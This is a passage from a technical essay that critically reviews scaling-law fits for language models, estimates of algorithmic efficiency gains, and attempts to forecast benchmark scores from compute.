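Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the models' published dimensions. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter with either set of counts. They also tested an error much like the embedding error of 2020, by adding or subtracting a constant of up to 40 million parameters for every model. α then ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio changed with compute. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that Chinchilla remains a reliable guide. But they used the same losses and formula throughout, so they could not have detected a fault in the formula.

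*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that more flexible curves fitted the losses better than the formula did, although they gave an exponent for the best split close to the formula's 0.51. Fitting the formula also requires runs with varied ratios of tokens to parameters, because the fit can hardly separate the two penalties if size and data always rise together. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the fitted value of A for models trained on Wikipedia was about 4.3 million when size and data rose together and 239 when the ratio varied.

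The most direct challenge comes from Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*. They argue that the two penalties are not independent, because extra data helps more when the model is also larger. They add one parameter, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula, which they call additive. For their main test, they sorted the runs in Farseer, an existing collection of training runs, into 14 groups by ratio of tokens to parameters. They set aside the eight runs with the most compute in each group, 112 in all, and predicted their losses from the runs that used less compute. The table gives the average error.

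| Tokens per parameter | Additive formula | Skaling formula | Separate power law for each ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 to 7 | 1.52% | 0.45% | 1.32% |
| 10 to 40 | 3.47% | 0.88% | 0.77% |
| 56 to 158 | 1.94% | 0.42% | 0.86% |

Within the observed range, the additive formula is accurate in the middle and inaccurate where model size and data are most out of balance. When extrapolated to more compute, it was least accurate in the band around the optimum, where people use it most. On a loss of 2, an error of 3.5% is 0.07, nearly three times the loss gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. An error shared by both models would not change which one has the lower loss, but it matters to anyone predicting the loss of a large run.

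The new formula's advantage is sometimes small or absent. On seven Farseer runs with larger models and more data than the rest, the average error was 2.46% for the additive formula and 2.31% for Skaling. On the original Chinchilla data, k is close to 1 and the two formulas do about equally well.

The floor is also no less uncertain than before. For Farseer, its estimate falls from 0.45 in the additive fit to 0.03 with Skaling. None of Videau and colleagues' runs came near the point where loss levels off, so a lower k can substitute for a higher floor in the fit. They therefore don't conclude from the low estimate that loss can fall almost to zero.

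Just one order of magnitude beyond the Farseer data, the two formulas differ about tenfold in the number of tokens per parameter they recommend. With Skaling, the best ratio falls slowly as compute grows (the exponent a is about 0.55). On a second set of runs, which Videau and colleagues trained themselves, the ratio rises (a is about 0.46). With 10,000 times more compute, these exponents imply roughly 70 to 170 times more parameters. The 2020 figure of 830 is still far outside that range, but the range is too wide to justify relying on a fixed ratio over many orders of magnitude.

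Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to runs that saw less than one full pass over the data, so it does not account for repeated data. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) extended it to cover this case and recommended smaller models with more passes. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) traces this advice to a base formula that was fitted to points from the 2022 study and described Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-pass runs poorly. With the base formula refitted, their method recommended larger models instead.

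Many developers now depart from the optimum on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, 12 times the highest ratio among the 112 runs in the Skaling test. Forecasting the loss of such a model from those runs would require extrapolating in the tokens-per-parameter ratio as well as in compute.

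## The estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain in language models

The Chinchilla formula describes a single recipe, but recipes improve from year to year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how fast they improved between 2012 and 2023. Using Erdil and Besiroglu's method for image classifiers, it added yearly improvement to the Chinchilla formula and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, progress at roughly that rate is equivalent to using about 22,000 times as much compute.

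### Adding the date to the loss formula

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 models with results on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103 and WikiText-2) or mostly newspaper text (Penn Treebank). For 231 of them they knew the loss, date, number of parameters and dataset size, which are the inputs the formula needs:

L = (A/N^α) · e^(−g·t) + (B/D^β) · e^(−h·t)

Here t is time in years, g is the yearly improvement in the use of parameters, and h is the yearly improvement in the use of data. Each text collection has its own A and B. The formula has no floor because the data were not sufficient to estimate one.

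A year of progress lowers the size penalty as much as multiplying N by e^(g/α) would, and the data penalty as much as multiplying D by e^(h/β) would. Compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute doubles every ln 2 / (g/α + h/β) years. The point estimates are α = 0.083, g = −0.001, β = 0.030 and h = 0.038, which give a doubling time of 6.6 months, while the median over bootstrap samples is 6.1 months. Samples with a high g tend to have a low h, so the sum g/α + h/β is much better determined than its two terms. The point estimates are therefore weak evidence that all the progress came from better use of data, although they imply this if taken literally.

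This was one of about 90 specifications, made by combining 15 versions of the formula with six strengths of a penalty on large coefficients. In some versions progress affects only parameters or only data, and in others the exponents differ between text collections or between transformers and older designs. Ho and colleagues compared the specifications by predicting each model's loss from a fit to the other models. Their preferred specification accounted for about 91% of the variation, with a typical error of about 0.22 in loss on a left-out model. They estimate that a year of progress lowers loss by about 0.1, so the error on one model is about as large as the effect of two years of progress, and the trend is visible only across many models.

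### Frontiers with a cut-off

Ho and colleagues also plotted the combinations of parameters and data that should match the loss of GPT-2 or Chinchilla on WikiText-103. They ended each curve where the number of parameters or the amount of data differed from the real model's by a factor of 1,000, because "extrapolating further out would not be reliable".

Limiting the curves to a factor of 1,000 each way is more careful than drawing them without limits, but it still leaves six orders of magnitude on each axis. For Chinchilla, the limits are 70 million and 70 trillion parameters, and 1.4 billion and 1,400 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was already near the upper end of the data's compute range, at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, whereas some 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP.

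### Nine years of compounding

The 22,000-fold figure has no such cut-off. It comes from a doubling time of 7.5 months, the median across all the versions of the formula that Ho and colleagues pooled. Nine years is 108 months, or 14.4 doublings, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000.

They call this a naive extrapolation and write that they never observed a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, in their data. They reasonably explain that to observe one, someone in 2014 would have had to train a model with thousands of times the compute that a 2023 model needed for the same loss, and early researchers rarely had that much. Not having observed such a gain doesn't refute the figure, but it means the figure compares recent models with old ones that nobody trained.

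A more direct check is to compare the compute used by models with nearly the same loss over time. Ho and colleagues did this for models with losses close to those of two earlier transformers, Megatron-LM and ALiBi. The estimated halving times for compute were 11.7 and 16.6 months, respectively, based on a handful of models over a few years. The table compounds these and the other estimates over nine years.

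| Estimate | Doubling or halving time (months) | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled median | 7.5 | 22,000 |
| Pooled, 90% range | 1.7 to 22.5 | 10^19 to 28 |
| Preferred specification, median | 6.1 | 210,000 |
| Preferred specification, 90% range | 3.3 to 11.3 | 7 billion to 750 |
| Models close to Megatron-LM | 11.7 | 600 |
| Models close to ALiBi | 16.6 | 90 |

A gain of 10^19 is absurd, because a million operations would then achieve as much as 10^25 did before. Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of the fastest doubling times and report them for transparency. Even without those doubling times, the two central estimates of the gain differ tenfold, and the direct comparisons give a much smaller gain than either.

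### What pooling the specifications added

Ho and colleagues reported a narrower range in the first version of the paper, in March 2024. Its abstract gave a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, whereas the published abstract gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. A 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% interval from the same analysis, so the uncertainty grew by more than the difference between these ranges suggests.

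Most of the difference comes from a change in what the interval covers. The first abstract used only the preferred specification, so its interval covered uncertainty about the coefficients but not about the formula, which is the mistake Chatfield warned about. The published range combines bootstrap results from different versions of the formula. In the table, combining them widens the range of nine-year gains from 7 orders of magnitude to almost 18.

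Pooling was not new in the published version. The first version had also pooled its ten best combinations of formula and penalty, giving 7.8 months with a 95% range of 1.5 to 17.6, but had left this out of the abstract. Ten such combinations can include the same formula several times. The published version includes each formula once, with its best penalty, and also corrects errors in the data. Its pooled 95% range is 0.9 to 24.6 months. (One passage of the published paper labels the range of 1.7 to 22.5 months as 95%, but the abstract and an appendix call it 90%, which fits better with this wider range.)

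Even the pooled range leaves out some choices, such as how to count training data. In the main analysis, D is the size of the dataset, regardless of how many times a model was trained on it. When Ho and colleagues counted every token processed in training, including repeats, the preferred specification's median doubling time fell from 6.1 months to 3.0. Over nine years, that would raise the gain by more than five orders of magnitude, to about 70 billion-fold. They had good reason to reject this count, since some of the models made hundreds of passes over the same text and learned little from the later ones.

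### Who trains the large models

Every specification in the pool also assumes that all models from the same date have equally good recipes. Parker Whitfill pointed out in a 2025 note on selection bias that this is false, and that the quality of a recipe may be related to how much compute its developers use. If so, the regression attributes some of the effect of recipes to compute, or the other way round.

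The bias can go in either direction, as an invented example shows. Suppose that loss falls as C^(−0.05), that compute grows fourfold a year, and that better recipes cut the compute needed for a given loss threefold a year. If well-funded laboratories also have better recipes, loss might appear to fall as C^(−0.06), and the regression would find a saving of only 2.0-fold a year. If instead teams with little compute can publish only when their method is unusually good, loss might appear to fall as C^(−0.04), and the regression would find a saving of 5.6-fold a year. Over nine years the true gain is about 20,000-fold, but the regression would estimate about 470-fold in the first case and 5 million-fold in the second.

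In a later post in Epoch AI's newsletter, a co-author of the 2024 paper called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepted that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. If that means each doubling takes nine times as long, the gain over nine years shrinks from 22,000-fold to 3-fold. The co-author still defended a rate of several-fold a year, arguing that different methods all point to rapid progress. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but most of those methods also use collections of published models, so they could share the same bias.

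### Experiments that explain less than tenfold

Controlled experiments avoid this bias because one team trains all the models. In a November 2025 paper, since revised, Gundlach and colleagues used such experiments to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

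Most components made little difference. Pre-norm reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87 compared with post-norm, a modern optimizer by 1.67 compared with a simpler one, a newer way of encoding each token's position by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed compute by less than 5%. Sanderson and colleagues ran a few similar experiments earlier in 2025 and, according to Gundlach and colleagues, found savings of about 1.7-fold each for position encoding and normalization.

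Multiplying such savings together overstates the total. The individual savings from four of the changes multiply to 3.55, but a transformer with all four older components needed only 1.33 times as much compute as one with the newer components. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than in a Model T. Components developed together suit each other, so replacing only one causes an extra loss of efficiency.

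All the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs (an older design that reads text one token at a time), together improved efficiency less than tenfold at this size. For improvements they couldn't test, such as mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, they used the literature to estimate a further gain of less than tenfold. That puts the combined gain below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

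### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and found that the transformer's advantage was not a fixed factor. The 7.9-fold saving mentioned earlier was for a loss of 5.3, and the 29-fold saving for a lower one. With still more compute, the advantage was about 77-fold. The fitted curves are

transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

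LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

The transformer's advantage is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's at equal loss. It grows as C^((0.093 − 0.067)/0.067), or about C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute, so each tenfold increase in C multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. A transformer with the four older components has an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, so those components shift the curve but hardly change its slope.

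Switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's also saves more compute at larger scales, where the two rules diverge. Extending these estimates to the largest training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, which together contribute nearly 1,300-fold, while everything else contributes about 2.6-fold.

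This makes a large gain much easier to explain, but it doesn't confirm the 22,000-fold figure. The two totals differ by a factor of 6.5, which might come from better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and many small innovations. They also cover different periods, since Gundlach and colleagues compare their total with progress from 2012 to 2023, while the 22,000-fold figure starts in 2014. Adding the two earlier years at 7.5 months per doubling would raise the 22,000-fold figure to about 200,000. The ranges in the table above are so wide that almost any total from a few dozen upwards would have been consistent with the 2024 estimate.

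### How far the reconstruction extrapolates

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. At 40 tokens per parameter, training takes roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP for the transformer and 10^17 for the LSTM. On the fitted curve, the largest LSTM has a loss of about 4.8. The 29-fold and 77-fold advantages seem to apply at lower losses than that, so they probably already depend on extending the LSTM's curve beyond the data.

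The total depends far more on extrapolation. On the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use, the largest runs of 2023 took about 10^22 FLOP, and an LSTM would need more than 10^25, thousands of times as much, to reach the same loss. The Epoch AI post objected to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", and the LSTM extrapolation spans about eight. Gundlach and colleagues used one-layer LSTMs because a second layer made them worse at every size they tried, but someone training an LSTM with 10^25 FLOP would be very unlikely to use only one layer. They also say that more thorough tuning at every size might improve how LSTMs scale. They had already lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 by turning off dropout, a standard technique for training LSTMs.

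They tested how much the slopes matter by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. If the curves keep their measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total efficiency gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. If the coefficients stay fixed instead, it ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The first range is fairer, because the second also changes the predicted losses at sizes they trained. They chose the 25% themselves, and the confidence intervals from the fit are much narrower. But it changes an exponent by only 0.0065. Porian and colleagues, using the same tokenizer on different data, got exponents for transformers between 0.092 and 0.106, a spread about twice that change.

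The Chinchilla part of the total also depends on disputed coefficients. Gundlach and colleagues used the original 2022 values, which give a saving of about 7-fold at 10^23 FLOP. With Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted values, the same calculation gives a saving of about 4-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated a saving of 1.25-fold to 1.6-fold, depending on scale.

The 2024 data already showed a hint of scale dependence. Ho and colleagues write that their preferred specification outperformed one that gave transformers their own exponents, but in their table of prediction errors, the one with separate exponents has 5 to 9% lower error at all six penalty strengths. The difference is small, and these tests mostly involved predicting models from similar ones. But the two formulas differ on whether a saving measured at one scale carries over to another, even though they predict the known models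 about equally well.

### What scale dependence implies for forecasts

If a few innovations save more as compute grows, measured progress can continue without new inventions. Compute for the largest models has grown about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, with the exponent of 0.39, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rises by about 75% a year, even if the transformer never changes. If compute grew only twofold a year, the advantage would rise by about 30%. In both cases, progress measured against the transformer would be zero. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a rate of algorithmic progress depends on the older model used for comparison, so a fast rate in the past doesn't guarantee any improvement over today's models.

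This matters most for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve their own algorithms. If past gains came largely from scaling up, better algorithms alone may not produce similar gains. In the Epoch AI post, the author now considers such a takeoff less likely than before, but also gives reasons why the limit might not hold. Researchers, human or automated, might find a design that improves on the transformer's scaling as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM's, or they might find many small savings that work at any scale.

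The post's stronger reply is that much of the progress may have come from data. Developers now filter their training text heavily and add text written by other models, but the experiments with LSTMs and transformers held the data fixed. The post also points out that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms alone can't explain.

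Evidence from a fixed target also suggests that scale doesn't explain the whole gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of this came from replacing LSTMs, and the Chinchilla rule saves little at that size. But training time isn't the same as compute, and some of the gain may come from better data or from software that keeps chips busier. If efficiency had doubled every 7.5 months, it would have improved about 2,400-fold over those seven years.

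This dispute can change a forecast's conclusion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses Ho and colleagues' rate, about threefold a year, to calculate what it would take for AI progress to start accelerating on its own. At that rate, each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper's rough estimate of the actual effect is 9%, so the condition isn't met. The Epoch AI post's best guess for progress is tenfold a year, including improvements made after the main training run. In the same calculation, that rate lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the condition is met. At 1.5-fold a year, the rate the paper attributes to Gundlach and colleagues for small models, the threshold rises to about 42%.

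These substitutions change one number and hold the rest of the model fixed, which is probably too simple. The paper notes that its calculation treats better algorithms and more compute as interchangeable, and that scale dependence would invalidate this assumption.

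## Projecting language models' test scores from compute

The language-model curves in the last two sections predicted loss, but most people want to know what a model will be able to do. Researchers measure that with test scores, such as the share of science questions a model answers correctly or programming problems it solves. Several researchers have extended score curves to larger models in the same way as loss curves. Some of these forecasts were accurate to within a point or two, and others were useless.

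### Why a smooth loss can give an uneven score

Many tests have a chance level as well as a ceiling. With four choices per question, random guessing scores about 25%. Researchers often rescale such scores to (score − chance) / (1 − chance), so that guessing counts as zero. A score of 40% then becomes 20%. Small models' rescaled scores may stay near zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, and those scores are almost no help in predicting how much compute is needed before scores start to rise.

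Scores on tests that require an exact answer can rise suddenly. If an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per token, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time, and at 90%, 35% of the time.

Multiple-choice tests pose another problem because a model's answer also depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong choices. In this invented example, three models answer three questions, and each model assigns the same probability to the right answer on all three questions.

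| Model | Probability of the right answer | Loss on the right answer | Probability of the strongest wrong answer (questions 1, 2, 3) | Questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 4.6 | 0.5%, 2%, 0.8% | 2 of 3 |
| Medium | 2% | 3.9 | 3%, 2.5%, 1.5% | 1 of 3 |
| Large | 4% | 3.2 | 3%, 3%, 6% | 2 of 3 |

The probabilities are low because the model could continue the text in many ways that aren't among the choices. The loss on the right answers falls by the same amount at each step, but accuracy drops from 67% to 33% and then goes back up, so the score can't be predicted from that loss alone.

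In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly a model's result correlated with its training compute. On ARC-Challenge, which tests school science, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the log probability of the right answer among all possible text. The percentage fell to about 40% when the result was the right answer's share of the probability given to the offered choices, and it was lower still for accuracy.

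A common remedy is to replace accuracy with a score that changes gradually, such as the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this didn't restore the lost correlation, because the Brier score still depends on the probabilities of the wrong choices. They suggest fitting separate curves to those probabilities. Their correlations are for single questions, though. Averaging over the hundreds of questions in a whole test removes much of the noise, but not a shift that affects many questions at once, as would happen if medium-sized models all chose the same kind of wrong answer.

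### Extending GPT-3's benchmark curves

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and published benchmark scores for all of them. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories, rescaled the scores and extended the trends to much larger models.

All eight models were trained on the same amount of text, which was far more than the small ones needed under the scaling laws of the time. A plot of score against size would therefore have made scaling look less useful than it was. Finnveden instead plotted scores against the logarithm of the loss and converted loss to compute with the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues. Beyond about 10^12 parameters, where those formulas contradict each other, the projection used the one that gives the higher compute estimate.

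Most categories looked roughly linear, so Finnveden couldn't tell from the data where an S-curve would bend, and fitted both straight lines and S-curves. Finnveden expected the lines to be too optimistic above 90% and the S-curves to be, if anything, too pessimistic. Three categories clearly didn't follow a line. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words had stayed flat and then risen sharply, and on ANLI, a set of questions people wrote to make language models answer wrongly, only the largest model's score had begun to rise.

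The eight models span a factor of about 1,400 in compute. Finnveden forecast that near-perfect scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, at a cost of about $1 billion. Models would more likely than not reach those scores with five or six orders of magnitude more, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. Finnveden lowered that range to roughly $10–100 billion to allow for better software and possible data shortages, and called all the conclusions tentative.

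*PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (Finnveden, 2022) checked the projections against Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. The paper added PaLM's scores to the graph without refitting the sigmoids. The average score was right on trend. Scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, were above their curve, and scores on common sense and reading comprehension were on theirs. Scores on factual questions, sentence completion and working out what a pronoun refers to were below their curves.

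This is a good result for the average, but PaLM used only about eight times GPT-3's compute, so it tested only a small part of the projection. Google also hadn't published PaLM's loss, so Finnveden inferred it from Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, which Hoffmann and colleagues had just corrected. And PaLM came two years after GPT-3 with some improvements to its recipe, so landing on the trend line arguably meant that the extra compute had helped slightly less than projected.

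In 2023 Finnveden added GPT-4, whose compute was probably about 60 times GPT-3's. This time the fit included PaLM, and the horizontal axis used the Chinchilla formula. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. One result was above its curve, two were below and one was on it, and the average was again about right. Agreement on four benchmarks that were already nearly solved only weakly supports the longer forecast.

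### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI had made its own forecasts before GPT-4 was finished. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes fitting a power law with a floor to small models' loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The small models were trained the same way as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The fitted curve predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately.

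The company also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. Its formula was

−mean(log pass rate) = A · C^(−k)

where a problem's pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve it. If a model never solves a problem, the logarithm is undefined, so the fit could include only problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and published the curve for the third-easiest group. GPT-4 landed almost on it. The forecasts for the other groups were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

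A thousandfold extrapolation is long, and a company that registers its forecast in advance can't adjust the curve afterwards. But the conditions were very favorable. One team trained all the models, chose a measure that was likely to follow a power law, and left out the problems on which small models gave no signal.

### A trillion dollars for 91 percent

In *Scaling AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2023) extended the published HumanEval curve to larger budgets. Lohn assumed GPT-4 cost $100 million and converted the vertical axis to a pass rate.

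| Training cost | Pass rate on the curve |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% |
| $100 million (GPT-4) | 74% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | just over 91% |

The last row is four orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 and at least seven beyond the models OpenAI had used for its fit. When the paper appeared, the record on HumanEval was already 94.4%. The system that set it used GPT-4 with adaptations for programming, so it needed no larger training run. Lohn concluded that ingenuity was producing better results than scale, and estimated that reaching 94.4% by scale alone would cost over a quadrillion dollars.

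I trust the conclusion more than the prices. The curve covers only the 23 problems in the third-easiest group, whereas the record is for all of HumanEval, on which GPT-4 scored 67%. The converted figure is also a geometric mean rather than an ordinary pass rate, because it comes from averaging logarithms. For two problems with pass rates of 100% and 25%, the geometric mean is 50% and the ordinary average is 62.5%.

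The figures also don't lie on a single power law of the kind OpenAI fitted. A power law through 64% and 74% gives 94% at $1 trillion and reaches 94.4% at about $1.6 trillion, so the published estimates must come from a flatter curve. The two curves differ by only three percentage points at $1 trillion, but by a factor of several hundred in the cost of matching the record. Neither accounts for the large gains that models later made by reasoning for longer before they answer.

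### Averages and single tasks

These projections were few, and their authors chose the benchmarks. A more systematic test comes from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models on three datasets and predicted scores in two steps. They fitted one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to error:

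error = ε − k · e^(−γL)

They then predicted the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which used about 20 times as much compute as all the models in the fit combined. The table gives the difference between predicted and actual error as a percentage of the actual error.

| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.1% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
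| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

If a model's true error rate on a task is 30%, a forecast that is off by 80% of that value would be 54% or 6%, which is too inaccurate to be useful. Forecasts of the average across tasks are much more accurate. Much of the improvement comes from errors on individual tasks cancelling out. If 17 forecasts are each off by 20% in random directions, their average is typically off by about 5%.

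Errors that all the tasks share don't cancel in the average. When Gadre and colleagues left their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, out of the fit from loss to error, their forecast of the RedPajama average was off by 10.6% instead of 0.05%, so the smaller figure was partly luck. They had also kept only the 17 tasks, out of 46, on which at least one small model scored 10 points above chance, which excludes the tasks that are hardest to forecast.

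*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly enough to follow the expected curve on only 18 of them (39%). As loss improved, scores on the other 28 fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

The share of regular tasks depends on the models as well as the tasks. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from another project that trained models on some of the same data. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one project and followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a yes-or-no question set, showed no trend in the second project because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might look regular with larger models or a different prompt, so 39% shouldn't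 be treated as a fixed property of language-model benchmarks.

Even the choice of text for measuring loss can matter. Among models with the same loss on ordinary web text, those trained on RedPajama did better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than those trained on C4. Among models with the same loss on computer code, those trained on C4 did better.

### Predicting scores directly from compute

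A December 2025 study disputes that single tasks are so unpredictable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted each benchmark's score directly to compute:

−log(score) = A / C^α

This is close to OpenAI's formula for programming problems, but it uses the logarithm of the average score instead of the average of the logarithms. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the score so that random guessing scores zero. The curve is S-shaped. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute cuts −log(score) by 40%, a score of 10% rises to 25%, then 44%, 61% and 74%.

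They kept the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20, fitted runs from 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. For comparison, they fitted the one-bend curve from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. These are the average prediction errors, in percentage points, on six of the twelve benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Power law in log score | Curve with one bend |
|---|---|---|
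| SciQ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| LAMBADA | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Average of all twelve | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Both curves were within 3 points on average, which is good for individual benchmarks. Each was closer on six of the twelve benchmarks, so a forecaster couldn't have known in advance which to use for a given test. A small miss in points can also be large relative to the score. On LBPP, a harder programming test, the power law was off by 1.5 points, but the models scored only about 11%.

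The better results are probably due in large part to the study's design. Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated less than sevenfold, used one recipe for all the models, and left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. They also fitted a two-step forecast like that of Gadre and colleagues to their own runs and found it less accurate, because errors in the first step carry over into the second.

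### When the small models score zero

Leaving out runs near chance works only if enough other runs remain. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) studied Delphi, a series of models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models scored close to zero until about 10^22 FLOP, and the largest scored 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to models of up to 10^20 FLOP was off by 13 points for the largest model, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points.

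Their solution was to make the test easier by varying amounts, either by showing the models part of a worked solution or by letting a stronger model influence each token. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7%. They then fitted one S-shaped surface to scores across compute and amount of help, and used it to predict scores with no help. Fitted to the same models of up to 10^20 FLOP, the version that used a stronger model predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points, a thousandfold extrapolation in compute.

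Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median projection error from 21 points to 4.3. van Adrichem and colleagues left some combinations out of their main comparison, including those where every model already scored above zero, so the 21-point error is for hard cases, not typical ones. The method also assumes that hints and compute can replace each other at a constant rate. This was roughly true for the models they tested, but their plots show that the assumption fits some families better than others.

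GSM8K also shows that compute predicts the score on a single task poorly when the training recipe changes. The errors that Krajewski and colleagues report imply that their largest models, trained with at most about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, solved roughly 58% of the problems. The largest Delphi model used at least twice as much compute and solved 26%. The main reason is probably that Krajewski and colleagues took a tenth of their training text from a collection of worked mathematics. Either team could have forecast its own next model's score reasonably well, but neither team's curve would have helped predict the other's scores.

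This agrees with research that Lourie and colleagues summarize in *Small-Scale Experiments*. Models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, settings, architecture or tokenizer. Forecasters who pool thousands of fine-tuned models from many developers can't rely on this and need other ways to deal with the differences.

### Scores that fell and then rose

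The Inverse Scaling Prize was a 2022 contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In Memo Trap, one of the eleven winners, a model must finish a well-known phrase with an unexpected word. Larger models have memorized more phrases, and they tended to write the usual ending instead. The organizers tested models trained with up to 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the results suggested that further scaling would worsen performance.

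Then Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tried the tasks on PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much compute. As PaLM models grew, scores fell and then rose again on six of the eleven tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on the other four. Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier distractor task, such as reciting the phrase. In their account, small models can't do either task, medium ones do the distractor and get the answer wrong, and large ones can do what the question asks. OpenAI saw a similar reversal with GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out.

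The recovery was often incomplete. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) points out that on three of the tasks counted as U-shaped, including Memo Trap, the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones. People had also searched for these tasks because scores fell over the range of models then available, so a change of direction outside that range was more likely than on an ordinary test.

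Scores can also improve with scale and then get worse. This happened on a prompt injection task, in which the text given to the model contains an instruction it should ignore. McKenzie and colleagues thought performance on tasks of this kind was likely to keep getting worse. Someone with results only from the smaller models would have forecast further improvement.

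## Frontiers fitted to earlier models and tested on later ones

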